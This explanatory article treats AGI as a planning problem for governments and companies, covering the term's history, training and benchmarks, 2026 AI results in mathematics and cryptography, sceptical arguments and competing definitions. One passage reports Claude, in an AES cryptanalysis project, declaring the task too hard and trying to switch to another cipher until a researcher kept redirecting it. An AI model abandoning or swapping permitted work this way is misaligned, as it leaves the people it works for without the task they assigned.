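# Artificial general intelligence as a practical question for policy and planning

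## What AGI means and who has to plan for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. These include drafting a contract, debugging software and planning a supply route, but not laying bricks. "General" distinguishes AGI from AI that does one job, such as a chess program. Definitions differ over how many tasks to include and which people to compare the AI with, but METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses nearly the same wording as the common definition and treats AGI as still hypothetical.

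Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) write in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that AGI has moved "from speculation to the centre of political debate". Several companies say they intend to build it. A ministry may need years to change a tax or a training system, so it has to start thinking about how to respond before anyone can say for certain what is coming.

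### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular manufacturing. It defines advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud cared about whether such systems could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, regardless of whether they were conscious.

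Gubrud argued that people, more than materials or machines, limit the scale of arms production and military operations, because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A machine that replaces the brain would remove that limit, and its owner could copy it without a twenty-year education. A state could then order a fully automated war economy into action without delay or refusal, and a rival of similar strength would feel pressure to build up first. Gubrud also expected human-level AI to do engineering work on its own improvement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, credits him with the first use of the term but quotes his definition without the words "industrial or military", which were central to his argument.

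The paper did not spread the term. Shane Legg, later one of DeepMind's founders, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to Burnell and colleagues. The researcher Ben Goertzel remembers the date as "2002 or so". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel writes that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", thought the title too provocative, and emailed friends for a better one. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The philosopher John Searle had already given the alternative, "strong AI", another meaning, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive of programs as good as the chess computer Deep Blue. Goertzel also had two doubts about the new term, both of which persist. He wrote that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea what intelligence is.

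The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The commitment therefore depended on a forecast of AGI, but OpenAI did not say who would make it.

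Eight years later, OpenAI was using the term much less. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman, its chief executive, keeps AGI in the company's mission but uses the term only twice, and writes mostly about who will hold power over AI and who will share in the wealth (Altman, 2026). He does not repeat the promise to stand aside. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further, which is much looser than the earlier promise.

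### How developers build and test these systems

Most of the evidence on whether AGI is close concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models get their abilities from training rather than from instructions that developers write. Developers build a large network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network does well on a training task.

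That training has two main stages. In pretraining, a developer runs a very large amount of text, and often images and audio, through the network, which learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than thirty countries and international organisations helped to guide. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but doesn't use it reliably.

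Most of the discipline comes from reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt tasks, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward comes from human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is right or the code runs, which lets the model practise at great scale with few people involved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes this second stage as the one that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

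The division matters for tracking progress because a measure of the first stage can miss gains from the second. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best score on the group's index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast from April 2024. The change roughly coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, though timing alone does not prove the cause. Reasoning models also do better when users pay for more computation per question, so a model's abilities can grow after its developer has finished training it.

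Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 100,000 such chips running without pause would take about twelve days. Regulators like this measure because they can quantify it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on some models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

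Compute is an input, however, and a developer with better methods can do more with less of it. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Outsiders had generally guessed too high, and they had little way to check because the leading companies usually keep these numbers secret.

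An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. Ordinary software around the model lets it open files, search the web, run programs and keep notes. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next. The same model can therefore look weak in a chat window and strong inside a well-built agent. Burnell and colleagues compare the difficulty of judging such a system to that of deciding whether a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They would test the whole system, including the tools, because that is what people will use.

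To compare systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks reach saturation, the point at which models score too high for the benchmark to separate them, within years or even months of their introduction. Scores can also rise because the test questions leaked into the training data. Even without leakage, a score may overstate how useful a system is in practice. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that produced working code which people still had to tidy and document at some length before a real project could use it. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that systems tend to do better in tests than in real working conditions.

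### Three stages between a capability and its effects

Suppose that an engineer says "AGI by 2030" and an economist says "no major effect on jobs until 2045". They sound as if they disagree by fifteen years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use this pair of dates to show that they may not disagree at all. (Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND study, and its human authors directed and checked it.) The study separates three stages:

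1. **A capability exists.** Some system can do the work for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
2. **The capability is deployed.** Widely used products or workflows include it, but its broad effects have yet to appear.
3. **It changes society.** Productivity, employment, national security or relations between states begin to shift on a measurable scale.

The engineer is predicting when the first stage will happen, and the economist is predicting when the third will. Both forecasts will be right if the steps in between take fifteen years. The developer has to test the system and may hold it back for legal or strategic reasons. Customers then have to buy it, settle who is liable for its mistakes, and rebuild jobs and procedures around it. Some will wait for a competitor to adopt it first.

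How long it would take is an open question. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades, which makes fifteen years look fast. They contrast this with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which reached 100 million users within two months. But the ChatGPT figure covers the time from release to use, while the electricity figure covers the time from use to economic effect, and a company can open thousands of chatbot accounts without reorganising anything. Sarma and colleagues also give a better reason to doubt the historical pattern, which is that a sufficiently capable AI system could help with its own deployment, as electric motors could not.

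The distinction does not settle every dispute. If the economist says 2045 because no system will be able to do the work before then, the economist's and the engineer's forecasts for the first stage conflict. A planner who receives two dates should therefore ask each forecaster about the other's stage. Policy advice depends on such details. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

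### Who has to plan

Planners need to watch different stages because they are deciding different things.

| Who plans | What they must decide | Stage to watch first |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators and regulators | Which developers and models carry legal duties, and what finding brings a duty into force | Capability |
| Defence and security planners | Which crises to prepare for, and which defences to strengthen now | Capability, including in unreleased systems |
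| Labour and education ministries | When to change training, job services and income support | Deployment, then social change |
| Finance ministries | How tax revenue, public spending and financial stability would hold up | Deployment, then social change |
| AI companies | When to add safeguards, how far to let AI do AI research, and what to disclose | Capability, inside the company |
| Their contract partners | What counts as AGI, who certifies it, and which rights then change | Whichever the contract names |

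Regulators have the hardest decision about when to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Regulators also cannot wait for AGI, because a system well short of it could still help someone attack a computer network or misuse biology.

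Defence planners are more used to preparing under uncertainty. They plan for a war over Taiwan without waiting for analysts to agree on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should treat AGI the same way, as a contingency plausible and serious enough to need a plan. A labour ministry can usually wait to see what happens in the market before it adjusts. A finance ministry has less room to wait, to the extent that it sets budgets and borrows years ahead on assumptions about wages and the taxes they yield.

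The companies see the first stage before anyone else. They are best placed to measure how much of their own research AI now performs, but Sarma and colleagues expect each to hesitate to publish such numbers alone, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators. The companies' business partners have a narrower but sometimes very large financial interest in what counts as AGI. According to *The Man Who Invented AGI*, a magazine article reposted by Briefly, OpenAI and Microsoft made a deal in 2025 that depended on what happens if OpenAI achieves AGI.

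Someone also has to put these plans together. Negele and colleagues found the strategies of the EU and its member states fragmented. They proposed that the President of the European Commission request a single AGI Preparedness Report, ideally within six months, from an author with both technical credibility and high political standing. The author would then present it to the European Council, where the heads of government sit. Their proposal covers prosperity, security and international stability together, which no single ministry could do.

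The work follows a rough order for all of these planners. They first judge whether AGI is near enough to deserve staff and money. If it is, they need a definition that suits the decision at hand, then measurements of what present systems can do, with a separate check on whether AI is speeding up AI research, since that could shorten every later step. They can interpret forecasts of AGI's arrival only after this work. Lawyers and negotiators can turn the definition and measurements into thresholds for laws and contracts, while planning staffs test their draft plans against scenarios and exercises. Plans for jobs, tax and financial stability draw on all of this. The last task is choosing when to act, which is the hardest to postpone because putting off the choice means waiting in practice.

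## Judging whether AGI is near enough to plan for

Between 2020 and 2026, AGI went from a topic that most ministries could ignore to one on which legislators and advisers wanted plans. Several developments, rather than a single discovery, caused the change. Evidence that models were improving built up over several years, companies spent heavily because they expected further improvement, and in 2026 AI systems began to settle research problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

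### From scaling curves to official reports

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, published measurements of how scale affects language models. A model's pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts unseen text, fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, its training text and its training compute. The loss followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by roughly the same percentage. Companies could now estimate how much better a larger model would predict text before they paid to train it, but they still could not tell which practical skills it would gain.

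AI developers have built larger models. Negele and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown about fivefold a year, training data 3.6-fold, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of each operation, threefold. At that rate, compute grows more than 3,000-fold in five years. But McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models suggests that outsiders have overestimated what went into at least one company's models, so planners should give more weight to what models can do than to estimates of their inputs.

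OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its rapid spread made AI hard for politicians to ignore. A year later the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit and founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

By 2025 people were using the term AGI in official settings. In January, at President Trump's press conference on Stargate, an AI infrastructure project, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was "coming very, very soon" (Hanna and Bender, *The Myth of AGI*, 2025). In September about 80 people from government, companies and research institutions met in the US Capitol to discuss how the government should prepare. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they thought existing government work was fragmented and aimed mostly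 at today's systems. Negele and colleagues published their call for a European preparedness plan in December.

Investment grew quickly over the same period. *SuperAI 2026* (2026), a set of conference notes in Chinese, records the technology analyst Benedict Evans's figures for four of the largest technology companies. The companies planned about $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from about $400 billion in 2025. The global telecoms industry spends around $300 billion a year. The companies' plans reflect their expectations, which could be wrong. Evans described the use of AI as widespread but shallow.

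Participants at the Capitol meeting still saw frontier models mainly as tools that depend on human direction. Within a year developers were leaving AI agents to work on research problems for days at a time, and a run of results in mathematics followed:

- **May 2026.** An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, according to OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*.
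- **July.** The mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomial formulas can run in reverse. Anthropic credits its model Claude Fable 5 with the result. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the counterexample fits in one social media post, which made it easy to check, and that the two-dimensional case remains open.
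- **September.** OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed. OpenAI certified the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. Scientific American also reported a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one, which OpenAI denied.
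- **November.** Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*.

An expert sometimes worked alongside the model, as Alpöge did on the Jacobian and Riemann results. How much the expert contributed matters a good deal to a planner, but it is rarely clear from a headline about a solved problem.

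### What two of the results show about generality

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message comes from its claimed sender. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition for new standards. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that the company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

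Several agents running on the model read the published research, ran experiments and exchanged messages. HAWK's security rests on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that attackers could exploit a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice if they could find it efficiently, but did not know whether this was possible. One agent dismissed the idea as infeasible, a second worked out how to use it, and the two then agreed that the attack succeeded. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

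The researcher who ran the project knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management. The agents therefore did several parts of a researcher's job themselves, from reading the literature to testing the result. This is evidence of some generality within research, but weaker evidence of generality across jobs, because the agents had a well-defined target and could check their success by running the attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written by a cryptographer, adds that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The agents had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had.

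Anthropic's second project shows a limit more clearly. Its researchers asked Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. In its first runs, Claude stopped and said the task was too hard, and it later tried to switch to a different cipher. A researcher had to keep telling it to look for something worth publishing. Claude then found a faster attack in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Deciding which problems deserve effort is part of a scientist's work. Claude did this badly here, although a few short messages from someone outside the field made up for it.

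The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a purer test of mathematical ability. It concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that the diameter never exceeds *n* − *d*, where *n* is the number of flat sides and *d* the number of dimensions. A cube has a diameter of three, which matches Hirsch's limit of 6 − 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded the limit by only about five percent. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*² or *n*³*d*, is always at least as large as the diameter.

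On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that the diameter of a polytope with *n* facets is bounded by a polynomial in *n*. The proof assistant Lean has checked it. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the result "remarkably strong" because the diameter stays too large even if one step can cross a whole face of the polytope, and because the number of dimensions required grows slowly with *n*. Specialists had not agreed beforehand on whether the conjecture was true, and most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running a public online collaboration in 2010 that did not settle the problem. The same release also settled the sunflower conjecture, the subject of another collaboration Kalai had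 run.

After this disproof, it is hard to argue that AI finds only short counterexamples or solves only problems that nobody had seriously tried. But the practical effect is small. The conjecture matters for the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under many constraints. The textbook version moves from corner to corner of a polytope, and the disproof means that no version restricted to those corners can be guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. Huiberts points out that real software uses many tricks that the textbook version leaves out, and that the smallest polytope in OpenAI's construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

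Outsiders cannot tell how independently the model worked. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the proof took, what the model was asked to do or how far people steered it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. The Lean check establishes that the theorem is true, but it does not help a labour ministry judge whether a similar system could run a benefits office, where nobody can write down the correct answer in advance.

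### The argument for planning now

The case for planning does not depend on AGI being here, or even on its being likely soon. It has four premises:

1. AI systems have gained abilities quickly, and there is no strong sign that this is about to stop.
2. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but it could plausibly arrive within the next decade or so.
3. The stakes are high enough that being unprepared could cost much more than preparing.
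4. Governments take years to change laws, budgets and institutions.

If all four are true, a government that waits for a confident date will probably start too late.

The results of 2026 support the first premise, as does Negele and colleagues' judgement that the evidence does not suggest a sharp slowdown before 2030. On the second premise, they consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. The exact odds may matter little. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would become more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent, but they agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

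The third premise covers a country's military position, its economic growth, and unrest if many people lose work. It is the hardest to quantify because nobody has seen AGI's effects. The fourth is better supported by evidence. Negele and colleagues point out that the EU relies on consensus, which slows its response to crises, and that member states hold many of the relevant powers over defence and intelligence but have no clear way of acting together.

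A simple inequality shows how far the argument goes. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives before a government that waits would be ready, *L* the loss that preparing early would avoid, and *C* the extra cost of preparing early. Preparing now is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a year of staff work would cost €10 million and avoid losses of €2 billion. It would be worth doing if *p* were above 0.5 percent. A €500 million computing programme with the same benefit would need *p* to be above 25 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the same evidence can justify studies and exercises without justifying a huge investment. *L* includes only the losses that preparation would prevent, so a disaster that no plan could soften does not strengthen the case for planning.

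Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can be a reason to wait and learn more, and it favours early planning only when near dates remain plausible and the first steps are cheap. The Federation of American Scientists lists options that mostly meet these conditions, such as building the government's own capacity to test models, running wargames and setting up trusted channels for information from developers. Participants at the Capitol meeting oversimplified when they broadly agreed that uncertainty itself strengthens the case for early planning. Their agreement is also not a survey of expert opinion, because the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation concerned with AI risk, co-organised and funded the event.

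By this standard, AGI is near enough to justify staff, studies and exercises. Someone who doubts that needs to argue that *p* is tiny or that planning would achieve almost nothing.

### Dangerous abilities can arrive first

A government may have to act well before any system meets a definition of AGI. Participants at the Capitol meeting expected the relevant abilities to emerge unevenly, and some warned that partial advances in reasoning could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. Negele and colleagues write that existing AI has already enabled largely autonomous cyberattacks and has shown potential for misuse in designing biological weapons.

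The attack on HAWK shows how quickly one such ability can appear. According to Anthropic, within a year language models went from failing to break the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. The attack affected no deployed system, because HAWK was only a candidate standard, but Anthropic has asked how researchers should respond if a model finds a weakness in cryptography already in use. Security agencies need an answer to that question whether or not the model counts as AGI.

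This part of the case holds even if AGI is impossible or the term is meaningless. It also requires different preparations, since replacing a weak signature scheme has little in common with reforming income support.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument that AI's effects will come slowly. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI, though important, is a tool people can keep under control, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades because better methods have to become useful products and organisations then have to adopt them.

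Electrification is their main precedent. Factories once had a large steam engine that drove machines throughout the building by gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric generator and kept everything else, which did not work well. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, which also required changes in training, hiring and labour law. In a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026) said that this took 40 years, and that the equivalent reorganisation for AI had hardly begun even in software engineering, an early adopter.

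Early figures on use fit this account. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cite a finding that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. These figures are from 2024, before agents became common.

Narayanan also thinks adoption is slow because agents are unreliable, not just because of habit. An agent that scores 70 percent might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Both agents would usually get the same benchmark score. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Other delays come from outside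 the software. Clinical trials, for example, can take 10 to 15 years however quickly an AI system proposes a drug.

If this is right, no announcement from a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan allows for an exception if AI starts to improve itself in a way that breaks with past patterns, but doubts that even this would automatically lead to AGI or rapid economic change.

Some replies concern the limits of what AI can do. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability. If some skill is missing, a company can pay people to record themselves using it and add the recordings to the next training run. This answers only part of the argument. A system could be capable of every task in a hospital and still lack legal permission, access to records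 and someone who will accept liability for its errors. Sarma and colleagues give a better reply, that capable AI could speed up its own deployment, but nobody has yet shown this happening across an economy.

People who expect very fast progress also concede part of the point. Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a model like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities.

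The mathematical results of 2026 weaken one of Narayanan's supporting claims. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow areas. The Navier–Stokes, Riemann and Hirsch results all came later, and they are too important to dismiss as narrow exceptions. He could still reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and he had predicted that AI would do best on such tasks. The originality of the proofs is also in some doubt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom, discussing a different OpenAI proof, complained that AI-generated papers often take ideas from the literature without citing them. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so this complaint bears more on credit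 than on what the systems can achieve.

The diffusion argument is largely unaffected, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not change how a company organises its accounts department. After a disappointing model release won them new supporters, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already warned, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, against changing one's view of AI's whole trajectory because of a single product. The warning applies equally to a single impressive proof.

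Slow diffusion is much less comforting in security, where it can increase the danger. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from electricity, but an attacker who learns of a flaw in a cipher does not have to reorganise anything. Meanwhile, defenders have to replace the cipher in every product that uses it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mostly affects what planners should do first. It suggests that labour and finance ministries have more time than a date for AGI would imply, but that security agencies do not. They still want governments to plan, by reducing uncertainty and building resilience, and Narayanan lists outdated regulation among the barriers that someone will have to remove. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence, and think such measures would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

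### "The Myth of AGI"

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender reject the concept of AGI, calling it a vague term whose definitions mainly suit the people trying to build it. They point to a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. They argue that talk of AGI helps executives attract private and public money while avoiding accountability, and distracts from present social problems. They say that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

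They also present the technology as much less capable than its promoters claim. They describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words, and list "doing science autonomously" among the things that belief in AGI leads people to expect of them. These models do begin their training by predicting words, but that is a poor guide to what the finished systems can do. The results of 2026 have seriously weakened this part of their case. Agents broke the HAWK signature scheme mostly on their own, and a model settled a question that had occupied specialists for decades. The cryptographer who assessed the HAWK attack urged readers to stop thinking of the models as "glorified autocomplete", and also to stop thinking that AGI had arrived.

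The companies still have a commercial interest in their claims, and larger sums now depend on it. That is a good reason to ask what outsiders can check, though it doesn't make the claims false. Anyone can run the HAWK attack or check the Hirsch proof in Lean, so judging whether those results are correct hardly depends on the companies' motives. Motives matter more when the companies control the evidence, for example about how much human help a model received. Even the companies' published results are not all equally well checked. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the company's mathematical output as of October, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

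The term "AGI" also remains vague. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Altman himself has called it "not a super useful term". Participants at the Capitol meeting wanted the government to plan around particular abilities, such as automating research or working without supervision for long periods. An official can test any proposal in the same way, by replacing "AGI" with the ability that the measure is meant to prepare for. A plan to replace vulnerable cryptography would easily pass this test, but a request for subsidies or an exemption from state law would need a better reason if it were justified only by the claim that AGI is coming.

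## Choosing a definition to plan with

The common definition of AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, is good enough for deciding whether to set up a planning team but too loose for most of the team's later work. A ministry forecasting income tax needs to know which jobs AI can do and at what cost, while a regulator needs a test that a company's model can pass or fail. Researchers and companies have proposed narrower definitions that might meet these needs, but the same system can count as AGI under one and not under another.

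### Six families of definition

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions that appear in forecasts and company statements. A planner will mostly meet these six families:

| Family | What counts as arrival | What a planner would watch |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Paid work that AI completes unsupervised, and its cost |
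| Occupational | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person ("high-level machine intelligence") | Individual occupations |
| Cognitive | AI matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult | Tests of memory, reasoning, perception and so on |
| Levels | A general system reaches a chosen grade of performance | Where AI falls among skilled adults, and on how many tasks |
| AI research automation | AI does nearly all the work of developing better AI | Research inside the leading companies |
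| Transformative effect | AI changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Growth, productivity and employment |

OpenAI's charter does not specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a test suggested by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, that is easier to apply. An AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer would hire it after seeing its work, without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's milestone is passing the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

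Researchers use "high-level machine intelligence" to mean two different things, which are easy to confuse. One is the wording in the table. The other is unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a definition that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes from a large survey of AI researchers. Software without a body cannot meet that standard, however well it reasons. The dates forecast in surveys can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded, so a planner needs to see the question as well as the date.

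The levels come from a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They grade performance from "Emerging", roughly that of an unskilled person, through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", which means better than everyone. They also separate narrow systems from general ones. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a general system needs some command of its own thinking, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification, but does not need physical skills. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it reaches "Competent", the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It judged in June that existing models were superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

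Grades suit a planner who wants to prepare in stages. But the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel point out that this scheme still treats generality as a yes-or-no property. They propose five grades for generality too, which would help a ministry distinguish a system that can do a tenth of office work from one that can do half.

The last two families give warning at very different times. AI research automation could come before the other milestones and bring them closer, but outsiders can hardly observe it. A transformation of the economy would become obvious to everyone, but only after it had begun. Forecasters often define it as a tenfold acceleration in growth, and METR cites a version from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that requires the world economy to grow by 10% a year. A finance ministry can build a scenario around such a number, but it should not wait for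 growth to reach it before acting, because by then its tax base will already have changed.

### How Hendrycks and colleagues score a model

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned the cognitive definition into a score. Their method has four steps:

1. They take a well-educated adult as the standard, rather than the combined knowledge of all experts.
2. They divide that adult's intelligence into ten broad abilities, or domains. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests relate to each other. The researchers leave out physical abilities such as touch and motor skill.
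3. They divide each domain into narrower abilities and specify tasks for them. General knowledge, for example, covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, with two points for each. One common-sense question asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.
4. They test the model, give it up to ten points in each domain and add up the points. A total of 100% means AGI.

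The equal weights are a choice, which they made to reward breadth. Speed at simple tasks therefore counts as much as reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored as follows:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
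| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zero for memory storage is the most useful score for an employer, because one task in that domain is to remember a user's corrections and keep applying them without being reminded. A new employee who could not do this would need the same instructions every day.

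GPT-5's total of 57% does not mean that it could do 57% of jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure neither specialised economic know-how nor the likely pace of automation. The score is also out of date as a measure of AI's progress towards AGI, because GPT-5 is more than a year old. In August 2026 their project page still listed only these two models, and no published score for a 2026 model has turned up. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the original scores.

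### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81, which sounds close to human level. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one zero makes the product zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the second answer is closer to the truth. Abilities depend on each other, so brilliant mathematics cannot make up for having no lasting memory. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

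M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which weak domains pull down even further. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

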